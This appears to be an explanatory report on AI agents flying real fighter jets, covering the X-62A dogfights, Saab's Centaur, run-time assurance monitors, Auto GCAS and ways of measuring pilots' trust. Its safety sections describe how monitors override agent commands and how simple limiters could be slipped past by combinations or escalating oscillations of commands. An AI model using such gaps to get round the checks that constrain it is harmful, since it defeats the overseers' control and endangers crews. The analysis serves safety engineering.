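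EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each supplied agents for the close-range flights. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021. The tests varied the starting positions and the opponents, and all weapons were simulated. Engineers could switch from one program's agent to the other's in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed tests for both programs within a few hours.

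Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulation results, without specifying them. The flights had shown that an agent could control a real aircraft. The next step was to test agents against real aircraft, which they might misjudge even if they followed their commands well against simulated ones.

### September 2023: a human opponent

The dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place over a couple of weeks at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Mock dogfights are dangerous even between two human pilots, and Valpiani pointed to dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the previous few decades. The team therefore began by having the agent try to escape an attacker, and only later let it attack. This order makes sense because a human pursuer can watch the agent's aircraft ahead and break off if it does something strange.

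The last setups were nose-to-nose. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is almost certainly their closing speed, with each flying at about 600. On a collision course, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second, leaving a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

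That distance also made these fights different from the ones in 2020. Under the AlphaDogfight damage formula, 84 percent of the damage an aircraft could do in a straight head-on pass came inside 2,000 feet. Heron's winning tactic relied on this close range, which the real aircraft stayed out of.

According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. A speaker in DARPA's video about the flights said that the agents broke none of the pilots' training rules. This is good evidence that the agents behaved safely in the situations the team chose, but weaker evidence about other situations, because the team had built up to each setup carefully and kept the conditions tightly controlled. Valpiani noted that no civil or military process yet existed for certifying learned software to fly an aircraft.

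Published accounts disagree about whether the program's 21 test flights included the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level* (2024) cites a Defense Department update that dates the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, and TWZ divides them among three test periods. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents completed 21 flights before the dogfights began. The dogfights took place in September 2023, the last month in the department's range, so its total probably includes them, though the 21st flight could have taken place earlier that month, before the dogfights.

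Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, gives a third count, about two dozen similar flights between September 2023 and May 2024. These may be later flights, since DARPA continued testing in 2024, or the original 21 with the wrong dates.

### Who won

The results against the human pilot are classified. In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, officials cite national security for withholding the win-loss record, and Valpiani says only that the agents "performed well in general." The 5–0 score given in some accounts comes from Heron's simulator match in 2020. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe at that point.

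A few public remarks hint at the outcome. In December 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall described a DARPA briefing on crewed versus uncrewed fighters and said "the AI wins routinely" in the way the test was set up. He did not make clear whether he meant simulated or real fights. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TWZ that the company's agent won 99.9 percent of its engagements, without saying where or against whom. That win rate almost certainly comes mostly from simulation, because 21 flights could not include enough fights to establish it.

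Kendall attributed the wins to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best pilot and a microsecond for the software. The microsecond figure exaggerates the advantage. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent made a decision every 20 milliseconds, or 20,000 microseconds, and a real aircraft then needs time to respond. An agent still reacts faster than a person, but the physics of the aircraft limits how much it gains.

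### What differed in the air

A real aircraft can break, so the team added rules against overloading the airframe before the live flights. Hefron said that agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations without those rules. Such limits can change which tactics work. At 200 meters a second, an aircraft limited to five g can turn no tighter than a radius of about 830 meters, compared with 590 at seven g. An agent that had learned to rely on the tighter turn would end up well outside its planned path.

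Real aircraft also respond with a delay. In flights of the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot at the controls, Singletary and colleagues set a limit on the g that their software could command. The software's commands stayed within the limit, but the measured g briefly went slightly over it because the aircraft took time to respond. If a simulator gets this delay slightly wrong, an agent can learn to start its turns too early or too late.

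When an agent performs worse in flight than in simulation, the cause can be hard to find. The first flights of van Hamersveld and colleagues' small interceptor drone went badly, and the fault could have been in the learned controller or in the camera that located the target. To test the controller without the camera, they gave the drone the coordinates of a virtual target. The drone could then intercept, so the controller had carried over to real flight.

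Like those virtual targets, the opposing F-16 in the X-62A dogfights reported its own position to the agent. This let the team study maneuvering separately, but it left out a large part of a real fight. An enemy would not report its position, and a fighter's radar or camera can lose a target or give a false warning.

### Changing the software between flights

Teams new to ACE often needed months just to learn its software. Each agent then went through simulation, first on ordinary computers and then connected to the aircraft's hardware, before it could fly. According to Search, a team from the Air Force's partnership with MIT did all this in six months with a new kind of neural network, and that was fast for the program.

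Once an agent was flying, changes came much faster. The learning took place on the ground. Engineers fed the flight data back into the simulator, trained the agent further and flew it again, sometimes within hours. The Air & Space Forces Magazine report describes them loading new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, or even after takeoff. For each test, APL coordinated changes to the agents, the test plan, the control laws and the onboard software.

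Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. This total measures engineering work rather than improvement in the agents, because retraining can change every weight in an agent's neural network without altering any code. Many of the changes were probably in the software around the agents, such as the safety rules and the connections to the aircraft.

Changing the software quickly is useful for research, but it complicates any claim about reliability. If the software changes almost daily, 21 safe flights are spread across different versions of the agent. They are better evidence for the aircraft's safeguards and the team's testing process, which stayed in place throughout, than for the reliability of any one version.

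### Kendall's flight

On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A with a safety pilot behind him. DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024) gives his description of the test. Kendall pressed a button on the stick to start the agent, which then tried to get into position for a simulated shot with a gun or short-range missile. Three agents flew a total of 10 or 12 close-range setups against an F-16 pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience.

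Copp reported that the aircraft flew at more than 550 miles an hour, pulled five g and came within 1,000 feet of the other F-16, half the closest distance reported for 2023. Hatch and Kozaitis reported in *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during several of the runs.

Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" and thought the agents would have done better against a less experienced pilot. This is the clearest public statement about how well the agents fought in the air, but it is only an impression. Even if they had won exactly 6 of 12 independent fights, their true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 79 percent. Three agents shared these setups, so there is even less evidence about any one of them. Nobody tested the prediction about a less experienced pilot.

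After landing, Kendall also said that this kind of software could be trusted to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight provided almost no evidence for that, because choosing a good moment for a simulated shot is a much narrower skill than deciding whether to kill someone. The agents had the opponent's identity and position, and there were no civilians or friendly aircraft to distinguish from it.

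The flight showed that the Air Force was confident enough in the arrangement to put its civilian head on board. Part of that confidence rested on the safety pilot and the safety trips. These helped protect Kendall if the agent failed, so the flight was a weaker test of trust in the agent itself. A pilot who relies on an agent in combat will not have a second pilot watching it.

### Longer ranges and real sensors

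Kendall said that CCAs would focus more on long-range attacks than on dogfights. Since then, test programs in the United States and Sweden have been moving toward longer ranges and agents that use an aircraft's own sensors. The table lists the main flights from 2022 onward.

| Date | Aircraft | Kind of test | Opponent | How the agent located it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | X-62A | Close range | Simulated | Simulated data |
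| December 2022 | X-62A | Long range | Simulated | Simulated data |
| September 2023 | X-62A | Close range | Crewed F-16 | Data sent by the F-16 |
| May 2024 | X-62A | Close range | Crewed F-16 | Data sent by the F-16 |
| May–June 2025 | Gripen E | Long range | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Own sensors and a radar aircraft |
| April 2026 | X-62A | Intercept, range unpublished | T-38 jet | Own infrared sensor |
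| July 2026 | VENOM F-16 | Basic flight | None reported | Not applicable |

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew Centaur, an AI agent for long-range air combat, in a Gripen E fighter. According to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), the first flight was on May 28, 2025, and by the third, on June 3, Centaur was fighting a crewed Gripen D. It maneuvered the Gripen E using target data from the aircraft's sensors and told the pilot, who remained in command, when to fire simulated weapons.

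The team varied the aircraft's starting distance, speed and angle of approach. A radar aircraft gave both sides extra information, but in some fights the team cut off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it. These conditions were more realistic than those in the X-62A's dogfights, though three flights are too few to establish how reliable the agent is.

Saab's chief innovation officer, Marcus Wandt, who is also a test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human would beat an opponent supported by such software. The published account gives no score. Saab also pointed out that it had used a fighter of the kind air forces buy rather than an experimental aircraft like the X-62A. That is an advantage if the aim is to put the software into service. The company has said Centaur could later extend to close-range combat, but these flights did not test that.

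### The X-62A in 2026

The X-62A has also been used to test more than dogfighting. Stickney reports in *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* that a Lockheed agent flew missile-evasion tests on the aircraft, and dates the milestone to February 23, 2026. The missiles were presumably simulated, because the X-62A carries a crew. Army Recognition suggests that such an agent could help an aircraft escape as a last resort after straying into an enemy's range. Evading a missile is a narrower task than winning a fight, but it could matter at close or long range.

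In April, the X-62A flew 27 intercepts over eight flights in a test called HAVE HEAT. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the agent steered toward a real T-38 jet using live data from an infrared sensor. The sensor detects heat without sending out a signal, so it does not reveal the fighter's position as radar can, but it can lose a target that does not stand out against the sky.

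In HAVE HEAT, the agent no longer depended on the other aircraft to report its position, which had been one of the biggest limitations of the earlier dogfights. However, its task was to fly into a good position for an intercept, and the public accounts do not describe the T-38 fighting back. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), integrating the agents with the aircraft and testing them on the ground took only three months. The Air Force is now adding a radar and more computing power so that agents can use several sensors at once.

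### DARPA's next program and the VENOM F-16s

DARPA's successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims to develop agents for long-range combat between groups of aircraft, where information is incomplete and the enemy may be trying to deceive them. Aerospace America reports that DARPA has invested more than $132 million so far.

AIR uses F-16s modified under Project VENOM, which the Air Force and DARPA began as part of ACE. The first reached Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024. Engineers added equipment that lets an agent control the jet and its sensors without changing the F-16's core software. As on the X-62A, a pilot stays on board and can switch between human and AI control.

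King (2026), in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, reports that the modified aircraft first flew in June 2026 and first flew with an agent in control in July. On the July flight, the pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. The flight tested the aircraft and its new equipment, and King reports no combat.

Valpiani, who had become a brigadier general and AIR's program manager, described the next steps to Aerospace America. The agents would begin with basic fighter maneuvers and then fight one-on-one at increasing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. They would then fight two against two and finally four against four. Fighting four against four takes a new human pilot perhaps one or two years to learn well. Electronic warfare and simulated missiles would make the fights harder.

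Like ACE, this starts with dogfights, but the agents will have to use the same sensors and communications as an ordinary F-16 pilot. Valpiani said that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on combat agents had used some form of simulation in place of what a pilot would really experience. But HAVE HEAT had used a real sensor and a real target three months earlier, so the difference is smaller than he suggested. AIR would add a fight in which the agents have to handle sensors, weapons, teammates and an uncooperative enemy at the same time.

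DARPA intends to pass the resulting agents to the CCA program, so AIR's later stages are more relevant to the Air Force's new jets than the X-62A's dogfights were. But the CCAs are already in production, while in the first AIR flights on public record, an agent controlled one aircraft between takeoff and landing.

### Tests in China

Much less is publicly known about China's work. Copp reported in May 2024 that there was no indication China had found a way to test such agents outside a simulator. But in 2023 Chinese researchers had published an account of a real dogfight between two small drones, one flown by an agent and the other by a person on the ground. A test with small drones leaves open most of the questions that the X-62A was meant to answer, and China may still not have flown an agent in a full-size fighter by May 2024.

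TWZ reported in 2024 that the Chinese military was working on projects much like ACE. A lack of announced flights is weak evidence that none have taken place, because the United States waited about seven months to reveal its first dogfight between an agent and a crewed fighter and still has not released the score.

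## Software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits

A safety pilot and a set of automatic trips backed up the X-62A's agents. An uncrewed jet has no safety pilot on board, so it has to rely more on software for safety. One approach is run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler program monitors the agent's commands and replaces any that would break a safety limit.

### Why engineers cannot check the agent line by line

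With conventional flight software, engineers can trace a requirement, such as a minimum altitude, to the lines of code that enforce it, and then test those lines. A learned agent has no separate code for each requirement, and a single weight in its neural network may affect almost every maneuver. An engineer could read all the weights and still not know whether the agent will ever dive into the ground.

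The alternative, flying the agent until a failure looks unlikely enough, takes an impractical amount of flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives commercial aviation's threshold for the worst failures as one in a billion flight hours. If an agent flew *N* hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate would be about 3/*N* per hour. Meeting the civil standard by flight testing alone would therefore take about three billion hours. A standard of one failure in 100,000 hours would still take 300,000 hours, and engineers would strictly have to start again each time they retrained the agent.

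With run-time assurance, engineers concentrate on verifying the software that enforces the limits. That work does not get harder as the agent becomes more complex, and they do not have to repeat it whenever the agent changes. This suits a program like ACE, whose engineers sometimes retrained agents between flights. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the agent itself.

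### One cycle of run-time assurance

Each cycle begins when the agent proposes a command, such as a roll rate and a g-load. A monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict the aircraft's state one step later if it follows the command. From that predicted state, the monitor simulates a backup maneuver that engineers chose in advance, such as rolling upright and pulling up. If the backup would keep the aircraft within every limit and bring it to a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as a level circle, the monitor passes the agent's command to the aircraft. Otherwise, the aircraft starts the backup maneuver immediately. This is safe because the previous cycle confirmed that the backup would work from the aircraft's current state.

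The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft can be within its limits and still be certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which can no longer stop in time. They therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can stay within its limits from then on. A state *x*, which includes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, is in the safe set if *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, where *h* measures the remaining margin.

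Suppose the limit is an altitude floor and the backup is a five-g pull-up with the wings level. If the speed stays constant, the simplified flight model that Singletary and colleagues used for the X-62A gives

*h*(*x*) = *H* − *H*ₘᵢₙ − (*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

where *H* is the altitude, *H*ₘᵢₙ the floor, *v* the speed, γ the dive angle and *n* the g-load, here 5. The last term is the height the aircraft loses while pulling out. In a 45-degree dive, that is about 290 meters at 200 meters a second and about 650 meters at 300. An aircraft 500 meters above the floor is therefore safe at the lower speed and already too late at the higher one. Real software needs an extra margin, because this calculation leaves out the time the aircraft takes to roll upright and build up to five g.

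To keep the aircraft in the safe set, its commands must satisfy d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 whenever *h*(*x*) = 0. In other words, once the margin is gone, it must not shrink any further. A rule that applies only at the exact boundary is hard to use, so Hobbs and colleagues give a version that applies throughout the safe set:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

Here α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin does. If α is half the margin per second, a 400-meter margin may shrink by up to 200 meters a second, but a 40-meter margin by only 20. The software can then choose the command that satisfies the rule and is closest to the agent's, which is gentler than switching abruptly to a backup.

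Singletary and colleagues used a different gradual method on the X-62A. Their software added the pilot's command, weighted by 1 − λ, to the backup command, weighted by λ. Inside the safe set, λ = e^(−β*h*), where β sets how sharply the software intervenes. λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over completely.

In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on g, altitude and airspace. The software kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the software. Intervening more sharply would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. The software also started intervening well above the floor,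 and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. An agent could lose a dogfight because of these faults, though they would be minor on a transport flight.

A pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for a badly behaved agent. The software treats commands from both the same way, but an agent can change its commands many times a second and might find sequences that a person would never try.

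### Training rules and a head-on pass

Many of the limits for mock combat already exist as rules for human pilots. The 500-foot minimum separation comes from the U.S. Air Force manual *AFMAN11-214* (2022), which raises it to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather and in some student training. The manual allows unlimited maneuvering only at more than 5,000 feet above the ground. It also bans nearly head-on gun attacks within 9,000 feet of the target, three times the range of the gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

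Rules about distance and altitude translate easily into a function like *h*. Other rules are harder to translate because they depend on what a pilot knows. An attacker who loses sight of the opponent must turn away from the opponent's last known position, and pilots must assume that the opponent cannot see them. Software that follows these rules has to detect when it has lost track of another aircraft.

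These limits leave the least time in head-on passes. At the 2023 dogfights' likely closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft would close a 2,000-foot gap in about 1.1 seconds. If they were on a collision course and one turned away at seven g, it would move only about 145 feet sideways in that time. To pass 500 feet away, it would have to start turning about 3,700 feet from the other aircraft, and even earlier to allow time to roll and build up g.

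Two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on such a course would still be obeying the 500-foot rule, but neither could avoid breaking it by turning away on its own. The real passes were presumably offset so that the aircraft would miss each other without a last-second turn. The 9,000-foot rule gives pilots about five seconds at this closing speed, which is enough time to act.

Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground, because the other aircraft can turn. A monitor designed for the worst possible turn will intervene in many harmless passes, while one designed for an opponent flying straight may intervene too late. Singletary and colleagues left collision avoidance between aircraft for future work.

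Limits can also conflict. An aircraft avoiding a collision might have to dive toward the ground or leave its assigned airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. An integrated system searches for one maneuver that respects all the limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. A modular system deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may break a less important limit. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes an integrated system that the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners developed to avoid both the ground and other aircraft.

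### Limits on the X-62A and the XQ-58A

Few of the more than 200 limits behind the X-62A's safety trips are public. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives two of the criteria for breaking off the aircraft's dogfights, which are a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Both are twice the usual training limits, though Shield AI does not say whether the altitude is above ground or sea level.

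After a trip, the aircraft steadies itself before the safety pilot takes over. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that this can be "disconcerting" because things seem to get worse before they improve. Even so, he said every test was officially "low risk," meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

Engineers also tried to train the agents to stay away from the limits. After early flights, pilots told Shield AI that its agent closed in too aggressively for gunshots. The company's engineers then trained the agent with a closing-speed limit that depended on distance, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. Such training doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within limits, so run-time assurance would still be needed to stop it from exceeding them.

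The XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, is a closer match for the aircraft the Air Force is buying. Learned agents first flew it in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes its safeguards and the test team's preflight hazard analysis. The aircraft limited the agent's commands to set ranges and disconnected the agent if speed or altitude went out of bounds. The agent could also disable itself, and a remote pilot could switch it off at any time. The team assumed that the agent might do anything at any moment and looked for cases that these safeguards would miss.

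The limiters had several weaknesses. They checked each command separately, so they could not stop a harmful combination of individually acceptable commands, such as a hard roll during a hard pull. They also kept no record of earlier commands, so an agent could have rocked the aircraft back and forth more and more violently without exceeding any single limit. Limiters that simply clip commands have these weaknesses compared with a monitor that predicts where the aircraft is going.

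The altitude and speed bounds were also difficult to change, so the team could test the automatic shutoff only by flying to the real limits. The X-62A may be moving toward limits that are easier to change. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that tests in April 2026 included "enhanced safety rules" that enforce limits set by the user.

The third finding, which bears most directly on trust, was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status. A display reading "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the agent was in control, so a pilot could blame the agent for something it had not done, or assume it was flying when it was not. Bowers and Thomas recommended giving the pilot an unambiguous signal of the agent's status. They judged the safeguards as a whole effective but imperfect, and recommended doing this kind of analysis during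 design, while the aircraft is still easy to change.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The closest case in frontline service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which applies run-time assurance to a human pilot. The Air Force began putting it on F-16s in 2014. The software continually predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at five g. If that path would come within a safety buffer around the terrain on its digital map, the system takes over and flies the maneuver. It returns control as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

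In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

DefenceTalk reports that Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory does not date this total, so the current figure may be higher. It also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these ground collisions, which account for three-quarters of F-16 deaths. The F-35 received the system in 2019.

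The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system stays inactive during landing and aerial refueling, and when a failure affects a component it depends on. The pilot can interrupt it, turn it off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance.

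An unnecessary recovery, which engineers call a nuisance activation, could ruin an attack run or make pilots switch the system off. One pilot thought a single false activation would be enough to make pilots switch it off. To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly toward the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last moment a recovery could succeed. A recovery that starts later than that counts as nuisance-free, because a pilot aware of the ground would already have pulled up.

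### Why pilots came to trust it

Joseph Lyons, a researcher at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues studied pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, starting with the test pilots who helped develop it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) found in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the test pilots' trust depended on the lack of nuisance activations, on a recovery that resembled what a pilot would do, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Hobbs and colleagues add that the off switch and knowing about the 98 percent figure also helped. But test pilots see far more of a system's development than ordinary pilots do, so their trust may rest on knowledge that most users lack.

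Ho, Sadler and colleagues, including Lyons, later interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots in operational squadrons about how their opinions of the system had formed and changed (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017). In the first year, the pilots generally received the system well. The interviews also covered the system's reputation and the stories pilots told about it, which matter because many pilots will never see it in action.

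*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analyzed a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. The perceived usefulness of Auto GCAS was strongly related to how pilots used it and moderately related to its ease of use. This fits the interviews, but a survey cannot easily establish cause, and using the system might be what leads pilots to find it useful. Use is also what Lee and See call reliance rather than trust, and pilots might leave Auto GCAS on simply because it rarely bothers them.

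### How far the comparison goes

Auto GCAS is good evidence that fighter pilots will accept software that takes the controls away from them. It is weaker evidence that they will trust a combat agent, because Auto GCAS acts rarely and for a few seconds, while an agent flies throughout the fight. Valpiani told Defense News that Auto GCAS is only a backup and that pilots still have to keep track of the terrain themselves. By contrast, a pilot who hands a fight to an agent relies on it to fly the aircraft.

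Pilots can also easily share the purpose of Auto GCAS, since none of them wants to hit the ground. In the U.S. Air Force's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons contrasts the system with the cartoon paper clip that used to pop up on computer screens, which annoyed people because it had "zero shared intent" with them. Two good pilots can still disagree about how much risk to accept for a shot, as the Heron and Lockheed agents in effect did.

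Pilots can also judge an Auto GCAS recovery against a clear standard, because the system flies a familiar maneuver at a point when an alert pilot would already have acted. They have no such standard for a combat agent, whose best move may be one they don't expect. If pilots switch the agent off whenever it surprises them, it will lose much of its value.

The research on Auto GCAS therefore applies more directly to the run-time assurance around an agent than to the agent itself. Pilots might well trust a safeguard that intervenes rarely and flies a maneuver they recognize. But when Auto GCAS acts, the pilot is in the cockpit and can feel the recovery and see the ground. A pilot directing an uncrewed jet from another aircraft may see only that it has abandoned its attack for no obvious reason.

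The limits might also have to change in a war. A 500-foot separation rule protects both the crewed fighter and the jet beside it, but it makes less sense between an uncrewed jet and an enemy aircraft it is trying to shoot down. Commanders might accept a risk to an uncrewed aircraft that they would never accept for a crewed one. But loosening the limits would give the agent more freedom to make mistakes. An agent could also obey even well-chosen limits and still waste its missiles or leave the crewed fighter exposed.

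## How pilots' trust is measured

Run-time assurance limits the harm a bad agent can do, but the pilot must still judge how much to rely on it within those limits. DARPA wanted to track that judgment from moment to moment during a fight. Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't measure it directly. They infer it from what pilots say, what they do, where they look and how their bodies react, all of which can change for reasons that have little to do with trust.

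### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest way to measure pilots' trust is to ask them about it in questionnaires. Researchers use some questionnaires before an experiment to measure how willing a person is to trust machines in general, and others afterward to measure trust in the machine the person has just used. Only questionnaires address the attitude itself. But Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, point out that questionnaires interrupt the work and miss rapid changes because people usually answer them after several minutes. By then a pilot also knows who won the fight, which may affect the answers.

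Behavior is easier to record without interrupting anyone. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, lists five behaviors that software can log: whether people accept the automation's recommendations, hand it a task they could do themselves, override it, or leave it alone even when it makes mistakes, and how quickly they respond to its prompts. In Lee and See's terms, these all measure reliance, and a pilot's workload can change them as easily as trust can.

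An eye tracker in the helmet can show how often a pilot looks up from other work to check on the agent. Frequent checking may indicate distrust, but a pilot may also look up because the other work is easy or the fight is interesting. A pilot who never looks up may trust the agent completely or may be too busy to remember to check.

Body sensors can continuously record heart rate, sweating, breathing and brain activity. These signals mostly reflect arousal, which Ranes and colleagues consider closer to stress than to trust, so they left the signals out of their analysis. The problem is worse in a dogfight, because a hard turn strains the heart regardless of how much the pilot trusts the agent.

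| Evidence | Reading usually taken as distrust | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Low ratings | Losing the fight, a general dislike of automation |
| Behavior | Taking over, rejecting advice | Curiosity, training habits, spare time |
| Gaze | Frequent checks on the agent | An easy second task, an unusual maneuver |
| Bodily signals | Signs of stress | Hard turns, fatigue, a difficult second task |

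### The simulator tests in Iowa

For the ACE program, DARPA hired SoarTech, a Michigan company that develops AI for the military, to build a model of pilots' trust. Much of the data came from the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. Its director, Tom Schnell, had started in the late 1990s by using sensors on people's faces and chests to measure how much they enjoyed driving luxury cars. By 2019 the laboratory had spent more than a decade recording pilots in the same way.

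The journalist Sue Halpern watched one of the simulator tests in May 2021 for a New Yorker article, which Low (2022) excerpted as *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*. An Air National Guard pilot sat in a simulated F-16 while an agent flew it in a dogfight. During the fight, the pilot played a simple battle-management video game in which eight blue aircraft had to shoot down eight red ones. An eye tracker recorded when the pilot looked up and for how long. The pilot could also stop the fight at any time, which is known as "paddling off." The researchers treated looking up and paddling off as possible signs of distrust.

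The researchers set up some fights for the pilot to win and others to put the pilot in danger, without telling the pilots which were which. This let them compare each decision to stop with how the fight was going. According to Katharine Woodruff, who worked on the study, most pilots trusted the agent when it behaved appropriately and took over when it did not. One exception was a pilot who had recently ejected from an aircraft and was deeply suspicious of the technology. That pilot's readings may have been affected more by the ejection than by the agent.

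The pilot Halpern watched paddled off, taking control from the A.I., even when the aircraft could have gained a good attacking position. Asked why, the pilot told Woodruff that the aim was to "figure out my limits with the A.I." and learn which behavior was too cautious and which was deadly. A graduate student who had helped design the experiment replied that the pilot had "completely violated the construct of the experiment." But testing a new system's limits is a sensible way to decide how far to trust it, and a test pilot would do much the same. The behavior looked like distrust in the instrument data, and the pilot's reason for it emerged only in the conversation afterward.

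SoarTech's model combined pilots' interactions with the system and their physiological data. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that the company had measured and modeled pilots' trust by the end of the first phase, and that the next step was to compare that trust with the agents' capabilities. Without that comparison, SoarTech could not use the model to identify which pilots trusted the agent too much.

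### Counting disengagements

The most obvious measure of pilots' trust in an aircraft with a safety switch is how often they use the switch. Self-driving car companies report how many miles their cars drive per disengagement, which is when a person takes over. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) proposed hours per disengagement as the equivalent for combat aircraft. By then Javorsek had left the ACE program and was directing operational testing of the F-35.

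Javorsek noted that it would take 275 million miles of driving to prove that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The figure follows from the 3/*N* rule for failure-free testing. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million. The Air Force had one or two suitable test aircraft, so Javorsek argued for turning whole squadrons into test fleets. Javorsek also cited the think tank RAND, which concluded that miles alone were not enough because operators have to engage with a system to build trust in it.

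There is a further difficulty, which more flying would not solve. The number of disengagements depends on the pilot as well as the agent. Suppose an agent needs help *f* times an hour, the pilot notices and takes over in a share *s* of those cases, and the pilot also takes over *u* times an hour when there is no need. The rate of disengagements is then

*d* = *fs* + *u*

The same published disengagement rate can describe a dangerous combination of agent and pilot or a merely inefficient one. Suppose an agent needs help twice an hour, and its pilot catches half of those cases and never takes over needlessly. This combination is dangerous, and it produces one disengagement an hour. The rate is the same if the agent needs help once every two hours and the pilot catches every case but also takes over needlessly once every two hours, which is merely inefficient.

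The safety pilots on the X-62A never switched the agent off during the 2023 dogfights, so *d* was zero. Either the agent never needed help or the pilots missed the times when it did. The agents reportedly broke no training rules, which supports the first explanation. The zero is still weak evidence of how much the pilots trusted the agents, since a worried pilot with a hand near the switch and a relaxed one would both have produced it.

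One way to measure trust is to give the pilot a second task. Javorsek described a method in which the pilot divides attention between a mission commander's task and a partly automated dogfight, while a helmet-mounted tracker records the pilot's eye movements. A pilot who trusts the automation should be able to put more effort into the commander's task. The Iowa laboratory used this method in flight.

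### Nine pilots in live flight

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, asked whether signs of trust could be measured and computed in real time during a dogfight. Earlier research had mostly used simulated ground combat or civil aviation, and relied on questionnaires analyzed afterward. The Air Force Test Pilot School paid for the work and supplied nine pilots.

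The pilots took part in nine live-flight scenarios. In each, an agent was supposedly flying the pilot's aircraft in a dogfight, and the pilot had to monitor it while doing a mission manager's task. The team recorded the pilots' eye movements, mental workload and performance on the mission task, and identified three possible indicators of trust from the flights.

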